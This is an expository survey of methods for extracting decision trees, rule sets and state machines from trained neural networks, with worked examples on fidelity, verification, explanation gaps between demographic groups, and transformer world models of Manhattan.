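Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, which builds a decision tree by querying a trained network. An ordinary tree-learning program picks the test that best separates the classes, splits the training examples by the result, and repeats this on each branch. The examples soon run short, so the tests low in the tree rest on very few cases. TREPAN avoids this shortage because the network can label any input, including an artificial one. The procedure is as follows:

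1. Run the network on its training examples and use its answers as the labels.
2. Pick the branch where more growth could raise fidelity most. TREPAN multiplies the share of inputs that reach a branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch with 30% of the inputs and 10% disagreement scores 0.03, so it comes before one with 5% of the inputs and 40% disagreement, which scores 0.02.
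3. If fewer than 1,000 training examples reach the branch, generate more inputs and have the network label them. They must satisfy every condition on the path to that branch. Otherwise their values are random, with the same frequencies as in the training data.
4. Choose the test that best separates the network's answers. It may be an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold", which would take several ordinary tests to express.
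5. End a branch when it is very likely that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it get the same answer from the network. Stop altogether when the tree has 15 tests.

One of the four data sets in the paper describes 303 heart patients with 13 features each. The networks classified 84.5% of the test patients correctly, and the TREPAN trees classified 81.8% correctly. Trees that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data classified 71.0% correctly. The TREPAN trees gave the same classification as their networks for 94.1% of patients and had about 12 tests on average.

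These figures also determine the error agreement if the task is only to predict whether a patient has heart disease. The tree and the network disagree on 5.9% of patients, and exactly one of them is right each time. The network is 2.7 points more accurate, so the 5.9% must consist of 4.3% where the network is right and 1.6% where the tree is right. The network is wrong on 15.5% of all patients, so the tree repeats about 90% of the network's errors.

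The same calculation gives a very different result for another data set, in which the task is to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where copying of a gene begins.

| Measure | Heart disease | Promoters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the networks | 84.5% | 90.6% |
| Accuracy of the TREPAN trees | 81.8% | 87.6% |
| Fidelity | 94.1% | 85.7% |
| Error agreement (calculated) | 90% | 40% |

In both tasks the tree is about three points less accurate than the network. But the promoter tree repeats only two in five of the network's errors, so it would be a poor guide to why the network goes wrong.

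### Realistic queries and near-ties

The generated inputs can come from anywhere in the space of possible inputs, or mainly from the parts where real cases occur. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) uses realistic inputs because a small tree often cannot match a network everywhere, so it is better to use the available tests on regions where cases are likely.

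Craven tested TREPAN on six tasks with parts of the method removed. When TREPAN drew its inputs uniformly, ignoring the real frequencies, test-set fidelity dropped considerably on three tasks. When it generated no inputs, fidelity was clearly worse on three tasks but better on one, a telephone data set. The features in that data set depend on one another, and TREPAN draws each feature separately, so many of its generated inputs were misleading.

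Craven also extracted a tree from a network that controls elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. The network estimates the long-run value of stopping at a floor and of continuing, then picks the action with the higher value. A tree with only four tests chose the same action 89.4% of the time in the traffic pattern its training data came from, and slightly more often in two other patterns. The tree nearly always matched the network when the network rated one action clearly higher, and the disagreements were concentrated where it rated the two about equally.

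The tree is therefore better than its fidelity suggests for someone who mainly wants to know the clear preferences. Craven proposed adding a third answer, "either", for the near-ties. But the results table gives no majority baseline, so readers can't tell how much of the 89.4% a tree could get by always choosing the more common action.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, illustrate their own extraction method with a tiny network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour and size. Each property in the formulas below is 1 if the tomato has it and 0 if not:

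n₁ = max(0, 4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n₂ = max(0, 3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The network outputs "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ is at least 1. Both hidden units are *ReLU* units, which output their weighted sum when positive and 0 otherwise. For a medium red tomato, n₁ is 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 and n₂ is 3 + 3 − 5 = 1, so the total is 2 and the output is "ripe". For a small red tomato, both weighted sums are 0.

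| Tomato | n₁ | n₂ | Network | Rule "red means ripe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, medium or big | 1 | 1 | ripe | ripe |
| Red, small | 0 | 0 | not ripe | ripe |
| Yellow, medium or big | 0 | 0 | not ripe | not ripe |
| Yellow, small | 0 | 0 | not ripe | not ripe |

Suppose a grower has records of 1,000 tomatoes: 600 are red and medium or big, and 400 are yellow, half of them small. A test set from the same greenhouse also has no small red tomatoes. On that test set, "red means ripe" has a fidelity of 100%, against a majority baseline of about 60%, and a larger sample from the greenhouse would not lower it. If the grower switches to red cherry tomatoes, the network rejects them all, while the rule predicts that it will accept them all. Fidelity drops from 100% to 0%, although neither the network nor the rule has changed.

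Generated inputs could expose the problem in advance. TREPAN would test colour first, because the 1,000 real examples are enough for the first split and colour separates them perfectly. It would then generate more red tomatoes to check whether the network gives them all the same answer. The 1995 version takes their sizes from the overall frequencies in the training data, so a fifth of them would be small. The network would reject those, and TREPAN would add a test for size.

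Craven's 1996 version would not detect the problem. To make the generated inputs more realistic, it re-estimates the frequencies within a branch if they differ significantly from those higher up the tree. None of the red tomatoes in the records is small, so it would never generate a small red one and would extract the rule "red means ripe". In Craven's experiments, estimating frequencies within branches made almost no difference to test-set fidelity, but a test set with the same gaps as the training data could not have revealed this kind of difference.

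### Exact rules, and the cost of shortening them

NN2Rules derives its rules from the network's weights, without using any data. Within certain groups of inputs, each ReLU unit's output is a weighted sum of the input features. The method finds these groups for every unit in the first hidden layer, combines them layer by layer, and ends with the exact conditions under which the network outputs "yes". For the tomato network it gives two rules, "red and big" and "red and medium", with "not ripe" for everything else. Its fidelity is 100% by construction for every possible input, including combinations of features that no real tomato has.

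The method needs inputs with a fixed set of possible values, so Lal and Mithal sorted numerical features into three bins before training. They tested it on networks with two hidden layers, one of six units and one of three. They also made a shorter version of each list with only the rules that apply to at least one training example.

| Data set | Possible inputs | Rules in full list | Rules in shortened list | Fidelity of shortened list | Its fidelity on the network's errors |
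|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car acceptability | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The number of rules is a poor guide to how much a list covers. Dropping 96% of the rules for adult income lowered fidelity by less than one point, while dropping 19 of the 182 rules for cars lowered it by 5.5 points. The full list for adult income is exact, but hardly anyone could read it. It is about seven times as long as a list of every distinct "yes" case in the training data, which would have 1,793 entries. Lal and Mithal note that their method handles features in a fixed order, which breaks some rules into several narrower ones.

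The last column of the table shows the more serious loss. On the nursery data, the shortened list matches the network on 98.5% of all test cases but on only 53.1% of the cases the network gets wrong. Every rule in the list leads to "yes" and everything else counts as "no", so dropping a rule can only turn a "yes" into a "no". The network errors that the list fails to reproduce are therefore all wrong "yes" predictions for combinations of features that no training example supported, and these are the errors a developer would most want explained.

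The numbers behind these percentages are small. The published car scores are consistent with a test set of 346 cars on which the network made 13 errors. The shortened list would then have reproduced seven of those errors (53.8%) and disagreed with the network on the other six, and on only 13 of its 333 correct answers. A couple of cars either way would change the 53.8% a lot, but would not close the gap between the list's agreement with the network on errors and on correct answers.

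Lal and Mithal conclude that people can safely prune the lists to make them easier to understand. Their figures support this for adult income, but for nursery admission, an ordinary decision tree trained without the network's answers reproduced 87.5% of the network's errors, far more than the shortened list did. Lal and Mithal also compared their method with a version of TREPAN that used only the training examples and didn't generate more inputs, so the comparison provides little evidence about the original TREPAN.

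### Numerical inputs

*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) describes EC-DT, an exact method for networks with numerical inputs. The paper's networks have two hidden layers of five ReLU units each. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, so there are at most 1,024 on-off patterns, and within any one pattern the network reduces to a single weighted sum of the inputs. EC-DT turns each pattern into a rule and discards any rule whose conditions contradict one another.

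In one artificial task, a point belongs to class 1 if x₁² + x₂² is at least 5, so the boundary between the classes is curved. The researchers compared EC-DT with two approximate methods. One fits an ordinary C5 decision tree to the network's answers. The other, Extended C-Net, fits a tree to the outputs of the last hidden layer and translates its conditions back into the original inputs. These are averages over 100 networks:

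| Method | Fidelity | Number of rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | 97.5% | 38.7 | 1.9 |
| Extended C-Net | 98.6% | 11.1 | 6.7 |
| EC-DT | 100% | 13.4 | 11.0 |

Which of two structures is simpler depends on what the researcher counts. The exact method, EC-DT, produces far fewer rules than C5 but more conditions in total (rules multiplied by conditions per rule), roughly 147 against 74. The conditions also differ, since a C5 condition tests one feature against a limit, such as "x₁ is above 1.5", while an EC-DT condition tests a weighted sum of several features.

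### Proving that a rule always holds

A test set can show that a rule is false, but proving it true requires testing every possible input. The tomato example has six possible inputs. The adult income data allow 108,864 combinations, and a computer can easily run such a small network on all of them. But the number of combinations multiplies with every added feature. With 60 yes-or-no features there are more than a billion billion, and a single numerical feature has infinitely many values.

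A proof that the tomato network never classifies a yellow tomato as ripe has to cover every size. We can set yellow to 1 and, for each sum, choose the size that makes it as large as possible. The first sum is then at most 1 + 2 − 5 = −2, and the second is at most 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. Both units therefore output 0 for every size, so the network always classifies a yellow tomato as "not ripe".

The same approach fails for "red means ripe". With red set to 1, the sums can be as low as 4 + 1 − 5 = 0 and 3 + 2 − 5 = 0, which is not enough for "ripe". Both minimums occur for a small tomato, so a small red tomato is a counterexample. In a larger network, the minimums of different units usually come from different inputs, so a failed proof may leave the question open. The evaluator then has to divide the inputs into cases and try each one, and the number of cases can grow quickly.

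*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* shows that this difficulty is general. The paper defines a rule as a statement that if the input meets one condition, the output meets another. A rule holds only if no input breaks it. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a rule holds is co-NP-complete, so a false rule always has a short disproof that a computer can check quickly, but no known method can quickly confirm true rules for every network.

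A disproof can list which hidden units are on and which are off, along with the parts of the rule's conditions that the counterexample satisfies. Once these are fixed, a computer can efficiently solve the linear equations and inequalities that remain. Finding the right list is the hard part, because the number of on-off patterns doubles with every hidden unit. Ten units have 1,024 patterns, and a hundred have about 10³⁰.

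The paper states that, to its author's knowledge, nobody had previously tried to verify extracted rules, but Craven and Shavlik mention a 1995 method by Sebastian Thrun that can verify whether a rule agrees with a network. The method carries ranges of possible values through the network, much like the calculation for yellow tomatoes.

### Consistent, exhaustive and still wrong

The 2025 paper also examines sets of rules without reference to a particular network. Besides consistency, which here means that some network could obey all the rules at once, it considers whether a set is *exhaustive*, meaning that the rules leave at most one permissible output for every input. The tomatoes can illustrate both properties:

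| Rule set | Consistent? | Exhaustive? |
|---|---|---|
| Red means ripe; small means not ripe | No, the rules conflict on small red tomatoes | No, big yellow tomatoes are left open |
| Yellow means not ripe; red and big means ripe | Yes | No, small and medium red tomatoes are left open |
| Red means ripe; yellow means not ripe | Yes | Yes |

The last set is consistent and exhaustive but still misdescribes the network, so passing both checks does not show that rules describe the network they came from. The checks can still find faults, because an inconsistent set must contain a mistake and a set that is not exhaustive leaves gaps. For rules that compare single features with limits, deciding whether a set is consistent and deciding whether it is exhaustive are both co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in co-NP.

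For networks with numerical inputs and outputs, the paper proves that if a finite set of rules of the usual kinds is both consistent and exhaustive, any ReLU network that satisfies it must give the same output for every input. The proof starts from a network whose output varies. Such a network has a region where the output slopes and each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. Slightly rearranging the output values within that region produces a different function that still satisfies all the rules, so the rules do not determine the output.

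The theorem does not contradict the exact methods. NN2Rules predicts only a class, from inputs with a finite number of possible values. EC-DT's rules give the output as a formula in the inputs, whereas the theorem covers rules that restrict the output without referring back to the input.

### Between a sample and every input

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) distinguishes empirical surrogates, which researchers match to a model on a finite set of cases, from faithful surrogates, which must match it on every input in the domain of interest. The difficulty of checking for an exact match depends on the types of model. It is easy for two decision trees, because a computer can go through every pair of leaves, one from each tree, that give different answers and check whether any input could reach both. Deciding whether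 a tree matches a forest of trees is NP-hard. Vidal and Ferry note that many practical cases may still be solvable despite such results, and that general-purpose solvers for a common class of these problems have become at least a thousand times faster since the early 2000s.

Between the two extremes, a researcher can demand an exact match only for plausible inputs, such as those in regions that contain data points or that resemble the training data closely enough. The survey describes how this works for tree ensembles, which researchers shrink by removing trees and reweighting the rest. In a method by Emine and colleagues, a program finds a smaller ensemble, then searches for an input on which the two ensembles disagree. If it finds one, it adds that input as a constraint and tries again. An exhaustive search that finds no such input proves the match. Later work limits the search to a region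 that encloses a chosen share of the data, or to inputs on which the original ensemble is confident.

By this standard, "red means ripe" exactly describes the tomato network for every kind of tomato in the grower's records. This claim is stronger than 100% fidelity on a test set because it covers every input in a stated region, and it is more honest than presenting the rule as true of all tomatoes. But someone has to choose the region. If the grower bases it on past harvests, it leaves out the cherry tomatoes, just as the test set did. Limiting the guarantee to confident answers would similarly leave out most of the situations where Craven's elevator tree went wrong.

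### A faithful formula that predicts badly

When a network predicts a number, such as a cost, a surrogate will almost never give exactly the same answer, so fidelity needs a different measure. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, uses a *linearity score*. Write *f*(x) for the network's output and *g*(x) for that of the linear formula that comes closest to it, measured by the average squared difference. The score is:

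λ(*f*) = 1 − (average of (*f*(x) − *g*(x))²) / (variance of *f*(x))

This is R² with the network's output in place of the true values. A score of 1 means the formula reproduces the network perfectly. Always giving the network's average output would score 0, so the measure includes a simple baseline.

Eshbaugh trained a network to predict people's medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's linearity score was 0.9186. Eshbaugh then measured how well each model predicted the actual costs:

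| Model | R² on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
| Linear formula fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate closely matches the network, which is the best predictor of the three, but is itself the worst predictor. It misses about 8% of the variance in the network's output, while the network's R² is nine points higher than that of the ordinary linear formula. The part the surrogate misses is therefore large enough to contain the network's whole advantage over the linear formula.

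The surrogate did worse than the ordinary linear formula, which is harder to explain. If the network had learned the true average cost for every kind of person, the best linear fit to the network and the best linear fit to the costs would be the same formula. A linear pattern in the network's errors could explain the gap, but if all the scores came from the cases used for fitting, that pattern would have to account for 0.11 of the 0.13 that the network left unexplained. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² to 0.98, which is hard to believe for medical costs. Differences in how the models were fitted, or in the cases used to score them, probably explain part of the gap.

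The score of 0.9186 supports the claim that a linear formula predicts the network's outputs well for people like those in the data. It does not show that the formula predicts costs well, or that the network is nearly linear for other people. The surrogate's poor cost predictions are not evidence that it misdescribes the network. Like Zhou's advice on accuracy and fidelity, the result matters most to someone who wants one formula both to predict costs and to describe the network.

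Another experiment, on Californian house prices, tested a surrogate outside the range of its training data. Eshbaugh trained the network and the surrogate on the middle 80% of homes by income, then tested them on the top and bottom tenths. In the bottom tenth, the linearity score, which measures the surrogate's fidelity to the network, was only 0.289, so the surrogate no longer described the network well. In the top tenth the score was about 0.65, almost the same as in the middle group. Yet the surrogate predicted prices clearly worse than the network in the middle group and better than the network in the top tenth.

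## Explanations that are less faithful for some groups of people

Eshbaugh's surrogate for house prices described its network well in the middle of the income range and badly at the bottom. If the people a surrogate describes badly mostly share a sex or a race, they get worse explanations of decisions about them, and an average score hides this. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such differences by measuring stratified fidelity on four data sets:

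| Data set | People | What the model predicts | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 48,842 | income above $50,000 | two, by sex |
| Law school | 20,427 | passing the bar exam | five, by race |
| Intensive care | 21,139 | death in intensive care | two, by sex |
| Recidivism | 6,150 | reoffending | two, by race |

For each data set, the researchers trained two kinds of source model: a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and a neural network with one hidden layer. None of the models received sex or race as a feature. The researchers then explained each model with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates: a small decision tree and a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

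### Measuring the gap

The paper uses two measures:

gap from average = overall fidelity − lowest fidelity of any group

gap between groups = average difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups

For the neural networks the gaps were as follows, in percentage points, with the gap from average before the slash and the gap between groups after it:

| Data set | LIME | GAM | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
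| Adult income | 6.9 / 20.6 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.4 |
| Law school | 21.4 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 7.3 | 11.5 / 7.4 |
| Intensive care | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 2.0 |
| Recidivism | 0.9 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 |

The gaps for logistic regression were mostly smaller, and none exceeded 4.5 points. SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, but only because its contributions add up to the model's output by construction. Gaps appeared once the researchers limited the number of features. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), by Jessica Dai and colleagues, found SHAP among the methods more likely to show group differences. It measured fidelity by the features an explanation picks out, so the two results are compatible.

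For adult income, the explanations were 20.6 points more faithful for women, the smaller group, than for men. We can infer this because, with two groups, the worse-explained group's gap from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the better-explained group's share of the people. Here the gap from the average is 6.9 points, a third of 20.6, and women make up about a third of the data set.

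Part of that gap may arise because the network predicts high incomes more often for men than for women. It predicts a high income for about 20% of people, or roughly 25% of men and 9% of women, so an explanation that always answered "below $50,000" would agree with the network 16 percentage points more often for women. But the GAM's gap was only 2.4 points, so a large gap is avoidable even with these rates.

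LIME's overall fidelity here was at most about 86%, because fidelity for women was 13.7 points above the average and cannot exceed 100%. That is not far above the 80% that always giving the same answer would achieve. The paper also measures agreement by AUROC, the chance that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random person who got a "yes" from the network than to a random person who got a "no". LIME's AUROC was 95.7%, with a gap of only 3 points. LIME apparently ranked people much as the network did but put many men on the wrong side of the cut-off.

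### A surrogate with room for one test

An invented example shows how a small surrogate can fail one group even though the source model applies the same rule to everyone. A lender's model grants a loan if the applicant has an income above £30,000 or savings above £50,000. There are 800 applicants of working age and 200 retired ones:

| Income | Savings | Working age | Retired | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
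| high | high | 120 | 10 | grant |
| high | low | 280 | 10 | grant |
| low | high | 20 | 80 | grant |
| low | low | 380 | 100 | refuse |

A researcher allows the surrogate only one test and picks the one with the fewest disagreements. Testing income gives 100 disagreements and testing savings gives 290, so the surrogate tests income.

| Surrogate | Fidelity, working age | Fidelity, retired | Fidelity, all |
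|---|---|---|---|
| Grant if income is high | 97.5% | 60% | 90% |
| Grant if savings are high | 65% | 95% | 71% |
| Grant if either is high | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The surrogate's fidelity is 90% overall but only 60% for retired people, for whom always giving one answer would score 50%. For example, the model grants a loan to a retired woman with an income of £12,000 and savings of £80,000, but the surrogate predicts a refusal. If her savings fall to £40,000, the model refuses her, but the surrogate's prediction stays the same.

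The surrogate also makes the model look less fair than it is. The model grants loans to 52.5% of working-age applicants and 50% of retired ones, while the surrogate grants them to 50% and 10%, which widens the gap from 2.5 points to 40. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that such a change in the gap always equals the difference between the groups' average errors. Here the surrogate's grant rate is 2.5 points too low for working-age applicants and 40 points too low for retired ones, so the gap grows by 37.5 points.

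A surrogate can be equally faithful to a model for two groups and still misrepresent how evenly the model treats them, because fidelity does not depend on the direction of the errors. If a surrogate wrongly refuses loans to 10% of one group and wrongly grants them to 10% of another, its fidelity is 90% for both, but it shifts the difference in grant rates by 20 points.

### Is group size the cause?

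Some results on real data fit the loan example. On the intensive care data, LIME and SHAP had larger fidelity gaps between groups when they used fewer features. But in the 12 comparisons of global surrogates on data sets with two groups, fidelity was lower for the smaller group in six and for the larger group in the other six.

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used LIME on simulated data to test possible causes of the gap in faithfulness between groups. They raised the disadvantaged group's share of the source model's training data from 5% to 50%, and the gap stayed at 0.19 points for neural networks that did not receive the group as a feature. When they made a feature's relation to the outcome differ strongly between the groups, the gap reached 27.6 points for one kind of network.

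This suggests that adding more people from a small group will often not be enough. It does not rule out the mechanism in the loan example, because LIME fits a new surrogate around each person and has no shared splits to allocate.

The size of a gap also depends heavily on the set-up. Mhasawade and colleagues trained neural networks on adult income data with equal numbers of men and women and found LIME gaps of 6.7 to 7.8 points. Balagopalan and colleagues also tried balancing the sexes and found a gap of 19.1 points. The two teams used different networks and LIME settings.

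### Attempts to close the gap

One remedy is to balance the data used to fit the surrogate. In the loan example, counting each retired applicant four times gives 340 disagreements for the income test and 320 for the savings test, so the surrogate switches to the savings test. Fidelity rises from 60% to 95% for retired people but falls from 97.5% to 65% for working-age people. Overall fidelity drops by 19 points, and the gap between the groups only shrinks from 37.5 to 30 points, now in favor of retired people. Allowing the surrogate a second test would remove the gap.

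Balagopalan and colleagues balanced the groups in this way for their decision trees. This brought no significant improvement in most cases, and it substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression on intensive care data. They had more success with LIME, where they fitted each surrogate once, gave more weight to the points it got wrong, and fitted it again. This narrowed the AUROC gaps for neural networks on three of the four data sets, though gaps of one to two points remained on the adult income data. Neither method significantly changed overall fidelity.

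They also changed the source model, training the law school network to give more similar pass rates across races, and the tree's gap between groups fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But the original network had trained on equal numbers of passes and failures, and the new one had not. The gap was 3.9 points for a network trained without that balancing, and measured from there the improvement is less than half as large. The new network also predicted poorly, with an AUROC of 62.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

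Removing every feature that carried information about sex from the intensive care data reduced the accuracy gaps to 0.6 points or less. But the network then predicted death for only about 3% of patients, so a surrogate that always predicted survival would have matched it about 97% of the time.

Newer remedies train the source model to reduce differences between groups in its explanations. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) penalises differences in how much each feature contributes, and reports much smaller differences on four data sets while predictive performance remains competitive. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) narrows the gap between groups in how well explanations match the reasons people give. Neither result shows that the explanations describe the model more faithfully.

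### What a gap could do to decisions

To estimate the practical effect, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees a model's forecast of whether an applicant will pass the bar exam, together with an explanation. The simulation assumes these chances that the officer decides correctly:

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.81% | 90% |
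| Model is wrong | 64.97% | 68% |

The figures for faithful explanations come from a user study about beer reviews. The researchers assumed the figures for unfaithful explanations, reasoning that a bad explanation makes people doubt the model, which helps only when the model is wrong.

If the model is right 95% of the time, an unfaithful explanation lowers the officer's accuracy by about 2.5 points. In the most extreme case, with equal numbers of men and women, fidelity is 100% for one sex and 70% for the other, so the officer's accuracy differs by about 0.8 points between the sexes. The researchers estimate that this difference would lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants a year. This estimate assumes a difference of about three points between faithful and unfaithful explanations, and the researchers call for studies with real users.

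### How correlated features hide a protected one

A rule set can leave out a protected feature that the model uses and still have high fidelity, because other features often carry nearly the same information. Balagopalan and colleagues could predict membership of the smaller groups from the remaining features in all four of their data sets. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) found rule lists that agreed closely with unfair models yet looked much fairer.

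In another invented example, a model refuses all applicants from one ethnic group and accepts everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 belong to the group, and 475 of them live in the north of the city. Only 25 of the other 500 live there. The rule "refuse applicants from the north" gives the same decision as the model for 950 people, so its fidelity is 95%, but it wrongly suggests that the model decides by address. If the model did decide only by address, a rule based only on ethnicity would also have a fidelity of 95%, and it would wrongly suggest that the model uses ethnicity.

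Swapping ethnicity and address in a rule changes its answer only for people whose address and ethnicity do not match, so it lowers the rule's agreement with the model by at most 5 points here. Those 50 people form a dedicated test set, and the address rule is wrong about all of them. For a member of the group who lives in the south, it predicts acceptance, but the model refuses. An auditor can also change an applicant's ethnicity, keep the address the same and run the model again.

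When two features separate the model's answers about equally well, a small tree uses one of them, and the other then adds almost nothing. Which one appears in the rules can depend on chance differences in the sample. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes a similar effect in rankings of important features, where a postal code can be given importance that would otherwise go to race.

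If the model never receives ethnicity as an input, the auditor cannot change ethnicity in the model's inputs, and a rule about addresses may describe the model correctly. But a fidelity score cannot show whether the lender should use addresses that closely track ethnicity.

Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that no explanation method can certify that a model's reasoning is fair if it only queries the model. Their proof constructs a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly in use. This is a serious problem for methods such as LIME, whose artificial inputs can differ from real cases. It is less of a problem for an auditor who secretly draws a random sample of real cases, because the model cannot distinguish those cases from the rest and so cannot treat them differently.

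### Extensions to language models

Later work supports the finding that explanation quality can differ between groups, but the causes and sizes of the differences are still unsettled. The studies of language models also use measures other than a surrogate's agreement with its source model.

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, used five fairly small language models to test six methods that score the importance of each word. One of their measures removes the words that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's confidence drops. The scores for male and female texts differed significantly in 72.4% of the 5,040 combinations of data, model, method, measure and training run, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The differences persisted when the researchers trained two models from scratch on sentence pairs that were identical except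 for gendered words.

However, the model's task in those sentence pairs was to identify the gender, so the gendered words were the answer. On recidivism records converted into text, measures that partly mask words instead of deleting them showed significant differences in fewer than 40% of runs.

Language models can also explain decisions in prose. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these explanations vary by demographic group, but it describes its faithfulness measure as a rough heuristic. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) traces differences in faithfulness to particular feature values. These values triggered the same errors in every group but were more common in some groups than in others. The income test in the loan example fails in the same way. It is wrong about anyone with a low income and high savings, and 80 of those 100 people are retired.

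## A street map recovered from a model trained on taxi routes

A lender's model evaluates each applicant from a fixed list of features, but a model that gives driving directions must also track the car's location, because a turn that is legal at one intersection may be impossible at the next. The natural structure to extract from it is a state machine, which for a city amounts to a street map.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, learns the map of Manhattan from routes alone. Each training route lists an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", followed by an end marker. The transformer learns to predict the next item and never sees a map. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. The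 researchers trained separate transformers on three kinds of route:

- *Shortest paths* (2.9 million routes) connect the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides.
- *Noisy shortest paths* (31 million) are the best routes after random delays, standing in for traffic, have changed the length of each street.
- *Random walks* (91 million) take a random legal turn at every intersection.

Here the reference rule is the true street map, the source model is a trained transformer, and the extracted structure is the map that the researchers rebuilt from the transformer's outputs.

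### Histories and states

A *deterministic finite automaton* is a machine with a finite number of states, including a start state, and exactly one next state for each combination of state and input symbol. An invalid input leads to a reject state, which the machine never leaves. For Manhattan, the symbols are compass directions and each state is a current intersection paired with a destination, which gives about 21 million states.

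The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, can be used to define states without a map. If L(*h*) is the set of valid continuations of a history *h*, then two histories *h*₁ and *h*₂ lead to the same state exactly when L(*h*₁) = L(*h*₂). If this rule sorts all histories into finitely many groups, a finite automaton can recognize the valid sequences, and the smallest one has one state per group.

An invented town with four junctions shows how this works. A is in the north-west, B in the north-east, C in the south-west and D in the south-east. Two-way streets join A to B, B to D, and D to C, but no street joins A to C. Every trip starts at B, and for simplicity there are no destinations.

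| Junction | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| A | E (to B) |
| B | W (to A), S (to D) |
| C | E (to D) |
| D | W (to C), N (to B) |

The routes "W E" and "S N" both return to B, so the same continuations are valid after each. The route "W" leads to A and "S W" leads to C. East is the only legal turn at both junctions, so no single turn can distinguish them. But the continuation "E S" is valid from A, where it leads through B to D, and invalid from C. Someone with a complete list of valid routes and no map could group the routes by their valid continuations and would get four groups, one for each junction.

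### The compression and distinction tests

Now suppose that a badly trained model of this town takes only the last turn into account:

| Last turn | Turns the model accepts next |
|---|---|
| W | E |
| E | W, S, N |
| S | W, N |
| N | W, S |

After an eastward turn, the model ranks W highest, and W is legal at both B and D. Its top choice is therefore always legal, so it scores 100% on the usual *next-turn test*, which checks only that choice.

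Vafa and colleagues' *compression test* checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. "W E" and "S N" both lead to B, but the model fails the test because it accepts N after "W E" and rejects N after "S N".

The *distinction test* compares two histories that lead to different states, using the shortest separating continuations, which are valid after the first history but not after the second. Recall is the share of the truly separating continuations that also separate the histories for the model. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that truly separate them. For "W" (at A) and "S W" (at C), recall is 0 because both histories end in W and the model treats them identically. For "W E" (at B) and "W" (at A), the model accepts W, S and N after the first and only E after the second. On the map, W and S separate B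 from A but N does not, so recall is 2/2 and precision is 2/3.

A model can get a nearly perfect next-turn score without having nearly recovered the automaton, even though a model that accepted exactly the legal turns after every history would have recovered all of it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

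### Scores in Manhattan

For the compression test, the researchers picked two routes of equal length that led to the same intersection and had the same final destination. They had the transformer generate 30 continuations of one route and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. A turn counted as accepted if the transformer gave it a probability above 1%, and the pair failed if any turn was rejected. They also trained a *probe*, a simple model, to predict the car's position from the transformer's internal values.

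| Training routes | Next-turn test | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The next-turn scores are rounded, and no transformer was perfect. When the transformer trained on shortest paths generated routes between new pairs of points, 97% were the shortest possible. Yet it usually treated two routes to the same place differently, and it missed most of the differences between places.

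The random-walk transformer is harder to judge. It distinguished places almost perfectly but failed half of the compression pairs, and the compression test is very strict. If the 30 continuations averaged 40 turns each, the transformer would have to pass 1,200 checks in a row, and an independent failure rate of 0.06% per check would make it fail about half of the pairs. It passed every time when the test covered only one turn after each pair of histories.

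Its scores also depend on the probability at which a turn counts as accepted. These come from a smaller sample:

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| 0.0001% | 99% | 99% | 11% |

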